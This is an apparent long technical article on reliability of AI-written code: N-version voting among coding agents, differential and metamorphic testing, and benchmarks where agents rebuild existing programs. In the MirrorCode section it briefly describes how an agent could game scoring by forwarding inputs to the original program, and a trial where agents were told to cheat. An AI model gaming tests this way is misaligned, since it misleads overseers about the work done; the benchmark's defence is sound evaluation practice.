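In a 1997 article, *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, Les Hatton used results like these to argue for running several versions and voting on their outputs. According to Popov and Strigini's summary in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, he argued that the Knight and Leveson programs were more reliable in combination than alone, and that if versions failed independently, improving each one would increase the gain from combining them. Hatton concluded that the balance of evidence favoured diversity over other ways of achieving high reliability.

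The first step is sound and corrects a common misreading of the 1986 paper, which never claimed that N-version programming was useless. The second uses the assumption that the experiment's results had just contradicted. Popov and Strigini call the extrapolation a useful "what if" projection but criticise its use as evidence. If the students' versions had failed independently, their failure rates imply that an average group of three would have failed about once per million inputs. The groups actually failed about 40 times per million. Using three versions still helped, but nobody could have predicted how much from the reliability of the individual versions.

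Knight and Leveson's own reservation was that almost no experiment had checked whether the money for extra versions would have done more good if spent on testing or formal verification. AI agents make extra versions cheap, which removes much of that objection and gives researchers a reason to run the experiment again.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In 2026 Ron and colleagues gave the original specification, word for word, to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 models in total, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. The agents received fifteen worked examples, as the students had, and no suggestions about algorithms.

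The researchers kept the 200-test screen and the million random inputs. They wrote a new reference program in Python to supply the correct answers and checked it with 82 unit tests. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 produced programs that crashed immediately, and 4 produced programs that gave a wrong answer during the screen. The other 48 went on to the main test.

| | Students (1986) | Agents (2026) |
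|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures, if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs look better, but the comparison is imperfect because a student could fix a program that failed the screen, while the researchers discarded an agent's program that failed. Shape of Code adds that later studies of human programmers also found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, perhaps because the 1986 subjects were students.

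The agents' failures were not independent. There were 429 coincident failures, compared with 115.36 expected under independence (z = 29.2). The ratio of about 3.7 understates the dependence because one bad program accounts for most of the expected count. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would have coincided with those of other versions about 85 times by chance. The thirteen Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with 2.7 expected. The Python programs also had 419, as did the Rust programs.

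Versions written in different languages also often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues looked at all 761 pairs of versions in different languages. In 615 of them, at least one version never failed, which is good if one program is meant to cover for the other, but meant they could not calculate a correlation. Of the remaining 146 pairs, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Versions from different agent systems matched almost as often as versions from the same one.

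Whether the programs' failures look "exactly the same" depends partly on which million inputs the researchers drew. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) tested a slightly different collection of the agents' programs, in which fourteen versions each failed 421 times. It then ran two of those versions, one in Rust and one in Pascal, on five new sets of a million random inputs. Their failure counts never differed by more than two (374 and 372 in one set, 452 and 451 in another), but they were equal in only one set. The two programs evidently have slightly different faults that overlap almost completely.

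It would be unwise to rank the agents on this evidence, because the paper's results come from one attempt per configuration and another attempt may turn out quite differently. Every Codex program in the paper that passed the screen completed the million tests without a failure, but in the collection he tested, a Python program that Codex wrote with GPT-5.4-mini failed about 10,000 times.

### A circle and an angle

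Most of the agents' shared failures come from the ninth and fourteenth conditions, which check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

If a triangle has no angle above 90°, the smallest circle that encloses its three points is also the circle that passes through them. For a flatter triangle, the circle through the points can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the specification requires a test of whether these points fit in a circle of radius 6, the faulty programs wrongly report that they don't.

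This mistake is easy to miss in testing because the ninth condition is met if *any* suitable set of three points fails to fit. If one set really is too spread out, a wrong result for another set doesn't change the answer. This error masking, which Bishop described, helps explain how a simple geometry mistake can affect only a few hundred inputs in a million.

The third and tenth conditions caused a subtler problem. Each depends on whether three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. The glossary lets the programmer measure the angle clockwise or anticlockwise ("Either can be used in this problem"). In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, because an angle below π − ε in one direction is above π + ε in the other.

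The direction in which a program measures an angle can change the result when the program compares numbers to six significant figures. Suppose ε is 2.5 and the angle is 0.641591 radians. The lower threshold is 0.641593, so the angle is smaller and the condition holds. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 5.641594 and the upper threshold is 5.641593. To six figures both are 5.64159, so they count as equal and the condition does not hold. Some of the Gemini system's programs measured the angle in one direction and the researchers' reference measured it in the other, so those programs were counted as failing on inputs very close to the threshold.

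Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits the errors with the angle rule but not those with the circles. The specification asks whether the points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius, which is hard to read as a question about the circumcircle. The agents understood the question but used the wrong geometry. An overseer who clarified the specification might have prevented the angle errors, but probably not the circle errors, which were more common.

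### What the vote removed

The paper's abstract calls its results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The evidence comes from all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, which averaged about a third as many failures as single versions. Of these groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, so voting also protected against picking the worst program.

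Each language had 419 coincident failures, and the published counts can be used to work out how often the common fault survived a vote. Among the 21 versions that failed at all, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 versions share one set of failures and another two share a different set. The remaining totals fit if two more versions fail on the same 419 inputs as the 16 and also on some others, which would mean that 18 of the 48 versions have the common fault.

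A group of three fails on those 419 inputs if at least two of its members have the fault, as in 5,406 of the 17,296 groups. If those groups fail 419 times each and the others never fail, the average number of failures per group is 130.96, almost exactly the published 130.99. An overseer who picked one version at random would therefore get the common fault 37.5% of the time. Picking three and taking a vote would lower that to about 31%.

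About four-fifths of the fall in the average, from 387 to 131, came from outvoting the program with 10,469 failures. Nearly all of those failures were unique to that program, so any two partners could outvote it. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but here it did little about the mistake that many programs shared. An overseer could have removed the bad program more simply by testing it on a few hundred more inputs and discarding it.

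### Twelve models and 224 problems

The launch interceptor is a single small program, so the result may partly depend on its geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems instead in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote solutions to each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The three prompting strategies were a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. The models made five attempts at each combination, for a total of about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests.

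For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails *F*ᵢ of *T* tests and another independently fails *F*ⱼ, the expected number of shared failures is *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ/*T*. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 71.8% did.

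They then let the programs vote, counting a group as correct only if the majority passed every test for the problem. Average reliability was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To separate the effect of shared failures from program quality, they also calculated the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

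| Group | Share of the expected gain, three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all. But the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. An organisation that can identify its best model might do better to use it alone than to combine models by voting.

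The researchers also read roughly 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems. One problem required working out from the layout of a grid which values were connected. On that problem, 34 faulty programs failed in sixteen different patterns, but most of them contained the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the layout.

Several limits affect how widely these numbers apply. The study did not include the largest models available, and its models wrote each program from a prompt, without testing and repairing it as an agent would. The researchers also left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, so the percentages describe tasks of medium difficulty. The baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, but some are harder than others, and this must account for some of the correlation.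 In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such differences in difficulty are why versions fail together, and the resulting shared failures are just as much of a problem for a vote among versions.

### What a reference would have changed

Neither the students nor the agents could consult a running program. If they had been rewriting the gold version, its way of measuring angles would have been right by definition. An agent that could read the source would have seen which method it used. An agent that could only run the program would have had to try an angle within a few millionths of the threshold to discover that the choice of method mattered.

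The circle mistake would have been a divergence, visible on 419 inputs in a million. The chance that a screen of 200 random inputs includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08.

So even with a perfect reference supplying the answers, a screen of that size would have passed the faulty programs 92% of the time. Since the reference provides the expected results at no extra effort, the remedy is to run more tests. About 7,150 random inputs would catch the fault with 95% probability, and 10,000 would catch it with 98.5%. This is far more effective against the common fault than a vote among three versions. But it would not help if the gold version had also used the circumcircle, because the mistake would then be an inherited defect.

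A tester who suspected the circle code could expose the fault with one input. With five points, the ninth condition has only one set of three to examine, so no other set can hide a wrong result. If those three points form a flat triangle like the one above and the radius is 6, the faulty programs get the condition wrong.

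## Testing practice: comparing programs with each other and with themselves

Even when a reference program supplies the expected answers, an overseer still has to choose inputs, compare the results and interpret the disagreements. Compiler engineers worked out how to do this in the 1990s. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. Several C compilers exist, so engineers can check each one against the others. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, gave the method its name after using it for several years on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL.

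McKeeman also saw that differential testing could help with rewrites. A company that replaces an old compiler needs the new one to duplicate the old behaviour, or it will upset existing customers. Differential testing flags every new result that disagrees with the old one, whether or not the new result is correct. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes how Google's engineers compare two versions of one program in the same way.

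### The steps of a comparison

The tester first decides whether to compare whole programs or smaller parts. For a command-line tool, the whole program can be compared. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2026) instead compared single functions, working at the engineering company Bosch. Their harness turns raw bytes from a fuzzer into C values, passes these to the C function and (after conversion) to its Rust translation, and compares the results. A difference then points to one function. This works only if the rewrite has the same functions as the original, so they told the model to keep all names unchanged. Comparing whole programs leaves an agent free to reorganise the code, but each defect takes longer to find.

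McKeeman describes seven quality levels of test inputs for C compilers, from random characters up to complete programs that run, obey the C standard and print enough to reveal differences. Random characters rarely got past the compiler's first stage, which splits text into words. Grammatical programs got further, and programs with consistent types got further still. He also warns that testers can forget inputs such as command-line flags and configuration files. The first time his team generated flags at random, a compiler failed to compile its own header files.

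Two correct programs may print different timestamps or list the same items in a different order. The harness can give both programs the same clock and sort unordered lists before comparing the outputs. But either step can hide a real defect. If the harness sorts every list, for example, it can't detect a port that returns rows in the wrong order.

Rounding needs a tolerance. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, who test AI translations of scientific programs, offer three measures of the difference between output arrays *x* and *y*:

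L1 = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² )

Max = the largest |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

L1 can be the same for many tiny errors as for one large error. Suppose the arrays hold 1,000 numbers. If every number is off by 0.0005, L1 is 0.5. If 999 numbers match and one is off by 0.5, L1 is also 0.5. The maximum difference is 0.0005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it is the better measure when a single bad value would do harm.

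The harness then runs both programs and records all their observable behavior. McKeeman's harness sorted the outcomes into crashes, endless loops, abnormal exits and differing output. It discarded any test that crashed a comparison compiler, because he was only looking for bugs in DIGITAL's own. Weiss and colleagues likewise counted an error only if it happened in the Rust code and not in the C code. An overseer who does the same can't use the comparison to determine what the rewrite should do on inputs that crash the reference.

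An input that triggers a divergence is usually too big to understand, so the next step is to shrink it. McKeeman's tool deleted a statement or replaced a number with 1, ran the test again, and kept the change if the problem was still there. It cycled through 23 such changes until none helped. This typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. Shrinking can go wrong if it produces an input that has no defined result.

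Finally, someone decides which program is wrong. With several compilers, a tester can start from a majority vote. In a rewrite, the reference program is presumed correct unless a person reading the reduced test cases suspects a fault in it. Many of the cases will be duplicates, because random testing finds the same bug again and again until someone fixes it.

### Two campaigns against C compilers

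McKeeman gives no total for the bugs his team found, but he says new ones turned up every day, mostly in the comparison compilers. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and an input with 10,000 nested parentheses brought down a server. Developers disliked the method and usually objected that nobody would write such code. The computer scientist Tony Hoare summed up another of their complaints: "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that differential testing suits software that is already in fairly good shape.

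A group at the University of Utah took the idea much further with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Over three years, the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). GCC's developers gave 25 bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. The group estimated the cost at under $1,000 per bug. In a one-week comparison on the same compilers, Csmith found 86 distinct crashes and McKeeman's generator found 9.

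Csmith is about 40,000 lines long, and most of its complexity comes from analysing each test program as it writes it. The aim is to avoid false alarms from undefined behaviour, of which the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds, and from 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith uses several methods:

- It rules out some hazards by construction. Every variable gets a starting value, and functions never call themselves.
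- It analyses the program while writing it. If a new expression might change a variable that another part of the same expression reads, Csmith throws the expression away and tries again.
- It adds checks that run with the program. Arithmetic that might overflow goes through a wrapper function, and a remainder operation forces array positions into range.

Each finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, so the harness has a single number to compare.

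Csmith avoids undefined behavior, so nearly every disagreement it finds between compilers is a real bug, which is what a compiler developer wants. The drawback for a rewrite is that a generator built like Csmith would never test undefined inputs that users may depend on, such as oversized numbers for `atoi`.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program, whereas Knight and Leveson found shared failures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to most of the bugs being in optimisation steps, which work on an internal form of the program that each compiler's designers created independently. They concede that they would have missed a wrong answer that every compiler gave. An agent that translates a reference program line by line loses this diversity of design.

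CompCert, a C compiler whose core has machine-checked proofs, was the outlier in their results. Csmith found wrong output from the compiler's unproved parts, but six CPU-years of testing found no wrong output from the version under development in early 2011.

### How to tell whether a harness is any good

When a test run finds no divergences, the rewrite may be faithful or the harness may be weak. Testers have two common ways to find out which.

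Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests execute. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so an "if" contributes two branches. Low coverage shows that testing is inadequate, since no test can find a fault in code that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that testing is thorough. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite, line coverage rose only from 75.13% to 75.58% and branch coverage from 46.26% to 47.11%. Yet Csmith found bugs that the suite had missed. Its programs mostly ran the same lines of GCC as the suite did, but with different values and in different combinations.

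Mutation analysis measures detection directly. The tester plants small bugs in the program, one at a time, and counts how many the harness catches:

mutation score = bugs caught / (bugs planted − bugs that change nothing).

The subtraction is necessary because some edits leave the behaviour exactly as it was, and no test could catch those.

A tester might plant five bugs in the port of `atoi`, one at a time, so that it ignores minus signs, doesn't skip spaces, rejects the digit 9, returns −1 for "abc", or returns 2,147,483,647 for every number that is too large. The harness that runs both versions on all 4.3 billion four-byte texts catches the first four bugs and misses the last, for a score of 80%. The tester can see from the missed bug what kind of input is lacking, and adding "4294967338" raises the score to 100%.

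Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000* describes the technique as powerful but computationally demanding. The tests must be run separately for each planted bug, and a run can stop early only if a test catches the bug. Planted bugs also tend to be slips, such as a deleted line or a reversed comparison. The circle mistake that many agents made in the launch interceptor program was a misunderstanding of geometry, and a harness can score well on slips without containing an input that exposes a misunderstanding like that. Even so, the score is a better answer to the overseer's question than coverage is, and a later re-test of C-to-Rust translations used planted bugs in this way.

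### Opening branches that no input reaches

Some code runs only under conditions that a test generator is unlikely to produce. This is a particular problem for old COBOL business programs, which may depend on files, databases and other programs all returning the right thing in the right order. In July 2026, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express published a method for such programs, the Locksmith Loop, in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*. They used it to test Java translations of COBOL programs.

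A rule-based program with no AI model in it does the translation. The harness replaces every file, database and outside program with a stand-in whose replies it controls. The loop then alternates between two activities.

1. Six search algorithms vary the inputs and the stand-ins' replies to reach new branches. They stop when two rounds in a row add nothing.
2. An analyser picks a block of code that the search could not enter and works out which conditions are in the way. An AI agent supplies a way past them, for example by overriding a value or calling the block directly. The loop makes the same change in the COBOL and the Java, and keeps it if it adds coverage and the two programs still agree. Then the search resumes.

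On each test, the harness compares the blocks each program entered, the sequence of outside operations it requested, and the final values of its variables. It can compare blocks because the translator writes one Java method for every COBOL block, which would no longer be possible if an agent redesigned the program.

| Program | Lines of COBOL | Branches covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C (open source) | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
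| CBSTM03A (open source) | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.90%) |

The six algorithms all got stuck within two or three branches of one another, which suggests that the obstacle was the programs rather than the choice of algorithm. On the internal program, search alone reached 110 of 142 blocks, and the matching code changes let it reach another 25.

The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test, 166 out of 166 on the internal program. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the method accepts a test only if the programs agree. When they diverged, the agent proposed repairs to the translator, or to the tool that builds the runnable COBOL stand-in, and the loop continued. The perfect score therefore describes the programs after repair, and none of the 166 tests was held out. More usefully, the loop exposed real discrepancies, including some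 in end-of-file handling, data types and the order of file operations, though Ferenczi and colleagues don't say how many.

Forcing a block open may also put a program into a state that no real input could produce. If the old and new programs agree in that state, that is still evidence of a careful translation, but a difference between them might never affect a customer. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison also ignores values that change and change back during a run, differences in rounding between COBOL and Java, and errors that only Java can raise. It also preserves the old program's bugs, which they want because some "broken-as-usual" behaviour has become part of the product.

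### Checking a program against itself

Metamorphic testing can find some of the faults that a comparison with the reference misses because both programs share them. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to the computer scientist T. Y. Chen. The tester runs one program several times on related inputs and checks whether an expected relation holds between the results, without needing to know the right answer for any single run. The starting input is called the source input, and the inputs derived from it are called follow-up inputs.

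For `atoi`, one such relation is that a minus sign in front of a number should reverse the sign of the result:

atoi("-" + *s*) = −atoi(*s*), where *s* is a string of digits.

The GNU library's function returns −1 for "99999999999999999999" and 0 for the same text with a minus sign. The relation requires the second result to be 1, so at least one of the two results is wrong. A faithful port returns the same two numbers and also violates the relation, but comparing the port with the library would find no difference.

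The same relation misses the fault with the oversized number "4294967338", because the function returns 42 for it and −42 for its negative, which satisfies the relation. A tester could catch the fault with the rule that, of two positive numbers without leading zeros, the one with more digits should never give a smaller result. The function breaks this rule by returning 99 for "99" and 42 for the ten-digit number. The faults that metamorphic testing finds depend on which relations someone thinks of, and a broken relation doesn't show which run was wrong.

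The best-known success of this approach is again in compilers. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, started from the observation that a program run on one particular input usually leaves some of its code unexecuted. Deleting that code cannot change the result for that input. They call programs *P* and *Q* equivalent modulo a set of inputs *I* if

*P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*.

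Compiled versions of *P* and *Q* must then also agree on *I*. If they don't, the compiler has a bug. The test is demanding because a compiler must produce code that works for all inputs, so deleting the unused parts can change how it optimises the rest.

One program in GCC's test suite, for example, checks ten values and aborts if any is wrong. The values are always right, so the calls that abort never run, and the researchers' tool, Orion, could delete some of them. This made the function small enough for Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, to copy into the code that called it. Two optimisations then interfered with each other, and the compiled program failed to set up its data correctly. The original program had compiled correctly on every compiler the researchers tried.

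| | Csmith, comparing compilers | Orion, comparing variants |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | three years | eleven months |
| Bugs in GCC | 79 | 79 |
| Bugs in LLVM | 202 | 68 |

Of the 147 confirmed bugs that Orion found, 95 made a compiler produce wrong code, and developers had fixed 110 by March 2014. Orion is about 1,500 lines long and can test a compiler when there is no other to compare it with. But it relied on Csmith, since all but four of the 195 reports that Le and colleagues filed came from variants of Csmith's programs. *Finding compiler bugs via live code mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) extended the method to changing code that does run, and *QEMI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied it to software for quantum computers.

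### A ported CSV parser, tested both ways

An invented example shows how the two methods fit together. A CSV file stores a table as text, with one row per line and commas between the fields. If a field contains a comma or a quotation mark, the usual convention is to put the field in quotation marks and double every quotation mark inside it, so the field `5" pipe` becomes `"5"" pipe"`.

Suppose an old program has a parser that turns comma-separated text into rows and a writer that turns rows back into text, and an agent ports both. The overseer's harness generates random files and runs both parsers on them. Their outputs differ on a 200-line file, which the harness shrinks to `a,,c`. The old parser returns three fields, the middle one empty. The new one drops the empty field and returns two, which puts `c` in the wrong column. The agent fixes the port, and the outputs match on the next million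 files.

Many of those files contain text like `"5"" pipe"`. Because of an old fault, the reference removes the outer quotation marks but leaves the inner ones doubled, returning `5"" pipe`. The agent copied this fault, so both programs return the same text.

The overseer now tests a relation. Writing a row out and parsing the text should give the row back:

parse(write(*r*)) = *r*.

The harness starts with a row that contains `5" pipe`. The writer produces `"5"" pipe"`, the parser returns `5"" pipe`, and the relation fails in both programs. The original row is the expected answer, so nobody had to work one out. The fault is serious because the number of quotation marks doubles each time a user opens and saves the file, from one to two to four.

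Checking this relation can also miss errors that the writer and parser share. Suppose the agent's writer had put a backslash before each inner quotation mark, and its parser had expected backslashes. Rows would come back from the round trip unchanged, but no other program could read the files. A comparison with the reference would show the problem on the first field that contained a quotation mark.

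| Fault | Comparison with the reference | Write out, then parse again |
|---|---|---|
| The port drops empty fields | finds it | finds it, if the rows include empty fields |
| Both parsers leave quotation marks doubled | misses it | finds it |
| The port writes and expects backslashes | finds it | misses it |
| Both programs write and expect backslashes | misses it | misses it |

A relation can also raise false alarms. For example, a row with a single empty field may be written as a blank line, which many parsers skip. Whether that is a bug depends on what the program is supposed to do.

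Once the relation has exposed the inherited defect, the overseer has to decide whether to correct it in the port. Some customers may have scripts that undo the doubled quotation marks, and those scripts would damage correct data. If the overseer has the port corrected anyway, the harness will report a divergence on every file with a quotation mark in a field. The simplest remedy is to make the same correction in the reference, if anyone can still build it, and continue comparing the two programs.

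### A reference written to be checked

Instead of using an old program as the reference, a team can write one for the purpose, as Amazon did for Cedar, a language in which developers state who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's core. One is a model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs, and the other is the Rust code that customers use. The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust code has 15,693, partly because the model lacks the Rust version's optimisations, helpful error messages and parser.

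The team proved properties of the model, such as that a request is denied whenever any policy forbids it. They found four bugs while attempting the proofs. Proofs about the model don't cover the Rust code, so a harness generates millions of policies and requests each day and checks that the model and the Rust code agree. The harness also tests relations directly on the Rust code for parts that have no model and for properties not yet proved.

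| Check | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean reach the same access decision | 6 |
| Rust and Lean accept the same policies | 4 |
| Printing a policy and parsing it gives the policy back | 6 |
| The same, with the formatter in between | 2 |
| Policies that pass validation cause no type errors | 3 |

Comparison with the model found ten bugs and the other checks found eleven. The parser bugs closely resemble the CSV example. In one, the parser failed to convert escaped characters in text back to the originals.

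Some disagreements had causes other than bugs in the Rust code. In one case the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users. The team could do this because it was designing a new language, but a team replacing a program that already has customers usually can't drop features.

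Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Two appeared only with malformed policies, which the tests didn't generate systematically. Another made the validator run forever on inputs so rare that random testing never produced one. The team found it only when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes. Coverage was again a poor guide to test quality. One generator reached every line, but in a typical run, over a third of the conditions another generator produced were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to less than a tenth.

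An overseer could apply this idea to a rewrite by having someone write a short, readable model of the most important part and testing both the old and the new program against it. Disagreements between the model and the old program would reveal both inherited defects and mistakes in the model, though writing the model would take a lot of expert time.

### Changing the source before the model translates it

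Metamorphic relations can test the translator as well as the translation. If two source programs behave identically, their translations should too. Ludwig and colleagues used this to test AI models that translated sixteen scientific programs from CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming graphics chips, to the more portable OpenMP. Their tool, Kaizen, alters the source without changing its behavior, by adding unused variables, blocks that never run and misleading comments, and by renaming identifiers. The models then translate the altered versions, and differential testing checks the results on generated inputs.

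One program simulates nerve cells, which must rest briefly after firing. Kaizen had inserted two unused variables just above the line that counts down the rest period. The model was right to leave out the unused variables, but it also left out the countdown. The translation compiled and passed all three of the developers' tests, the smallest of which simulated 10,000 cells for ten steps. A generated input with 1,280 cells and a single step exposed the fault.

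Ludwig and colleagues used three fairly small models trained for this kind of translation, so the models' error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents, which compile and test their own work. How the fault went undetected is of more lasting interest. The method also has a weakness, because Kaizen checks that a change to the source is harmless by running the developers' tests, the same tests that missed the dropped line.

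Weiss and colleagues made similar changes to C code before translating it to Rust, also with models that are now old. They counted a translation as a success if the fuzzer ran out of time without finding a divergence. Most of the changes made little difference to GPT-4o mini's success rate, but having several versions of a function sometimes helped, because the system might translate one version successfully even if it failed on another.

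An overseer could use the same technique on a single important function when the reference is too slow or awkward to run often. An agent would translate several harmless variants of the function, and the overseer would compare the translations with one another. As with other separately written versions, this comparison would miss any mistake that all the translations share.

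## Benchmarks in which agents rebuild an existing program

In 2026 several research groups asked agents to rebuild whole programs, some with tens of thousands of lines, and graded the results by comparing them with the originals. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks on one of these benchmarks and none on another. The two benchmarks used different programs, but they also differed in how much help the agent received, how much money it spent and how many tests it had to pass.

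### MirrorCode

MirrorCode has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agent gets a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, documentation, some example tests and a tool that scores its work on those tests at any point. The agent has no internet access.

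Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, which Epoch AI took from the original projects' test suites, real data and cases written with a language model's help. Epoch AI hid an average of 34% of the tests from the agent. A task counts as solved only if the rewrite prints exactly what the original prints on every test, visible or hidden.

Scoring takes place in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original program. Otherwise an agent could match the original perfectly by submitting a few lines of code that pass it each input and return its output. Epoch AI also ran a trial in which it told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current set-up.

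At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Every model could rebuild small programs such as `uuid`, but none could rebuild the largest ones.

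Results are better if only the best attempt at each program counts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as finding at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs, and a run above 99% for four more. An overseer who can pay for several attempts may get results closer to these than to 56%, as long as they can use the tests to identify the good attempt.

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a harder version, so its scores can't be compared with the 56%. This version drops the small programs, and agents rebuild the other 15 in two languages each, usually Go and Ada, with up to seven days per attempt.

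### One missed test out of 2,001

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The one they failed was an edge case in a little-used command that edits date annotations, so under the benchmark's rule nobody has solved gotree. Epoch AI calls the rewrite near-perfect.

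A 100% pass mark is harder to reach when the test suite is longer. A rewrite that diverges on one input in a thousand passes *N* independent random tests with probability 0.999ᴺ. The table shows this probability for gotree's suite and for the smallest, median and largest suites in ProgramBench, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero.

| Tests in the suite | Chance of a perfect score |
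|---|---|
| 224 (ProgramBench, smallest) | 80% |
| 770 (ProgramBench, median) | 46% |
| 2,001 (gotree) | 14% |
| 14,645 (ProgramBench, largest) | about 1 in 2 million |

Real tests aren't independent, because one defect often causes many of them to fail. Still, "solved" is a stricter standard for a program with thousands of tests than for one with a few hundred.

The failed test is more useful to an overseer than the score because it shows which command is wrong. A laboratory that never edits date annotations might accept the new gotree anyway. It should worry more about behavior the tests don't cover. If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, it has about 680, and even passing on 680 random inputs would only put the divergence rate below about 0.44%.

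### ProgramBench

ProgramBench has more programs and gives the agent less help. Yang and colleagues, based largely at Meta, compiled 200 open-source projects and removed the source code. The projects range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent gets the compiled program and its documentation but not the tests.

An AI agent wrote those tests too. It had access to the source code, and it ran the original program on inputs and recorded the outputs as the expected results. It also measured which lines its tests executed and kept adding tests for the lines they missed. The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests. In a sample of 100 projects, they executed 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. On twelve projects that had dedicated tests of whole-program behaviour, the developers' tests did slightly better,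 executing 66.1% of the lines compared with 62.2% for the agent's.

A test that only requires a program to exit normally adds to coverage, but almost any program that doesn't crash will pass it. Yang and colleagues used an automatic checker to flag such tests, along with those that checked only for a very short piece of text, and told the agent to revise them. They then discarded any test that the original program didn't pass every time and any test that a dummy program passed. Before this final filtering, the dummy passed 3.7% of a typical program's tests with the checker, compared with 18.5% without it.

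This resembles mutation analysis with one very obvious planted bug. The filters ensure that the tests reject a program that does nothing useful, which is much easier than catching a program with one subtle mistake.

In the first results, dated 6 May 2026, none of nine models fully reproduced any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Less than a week later, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's authors, announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to fully reproduce a program. It did so at two effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

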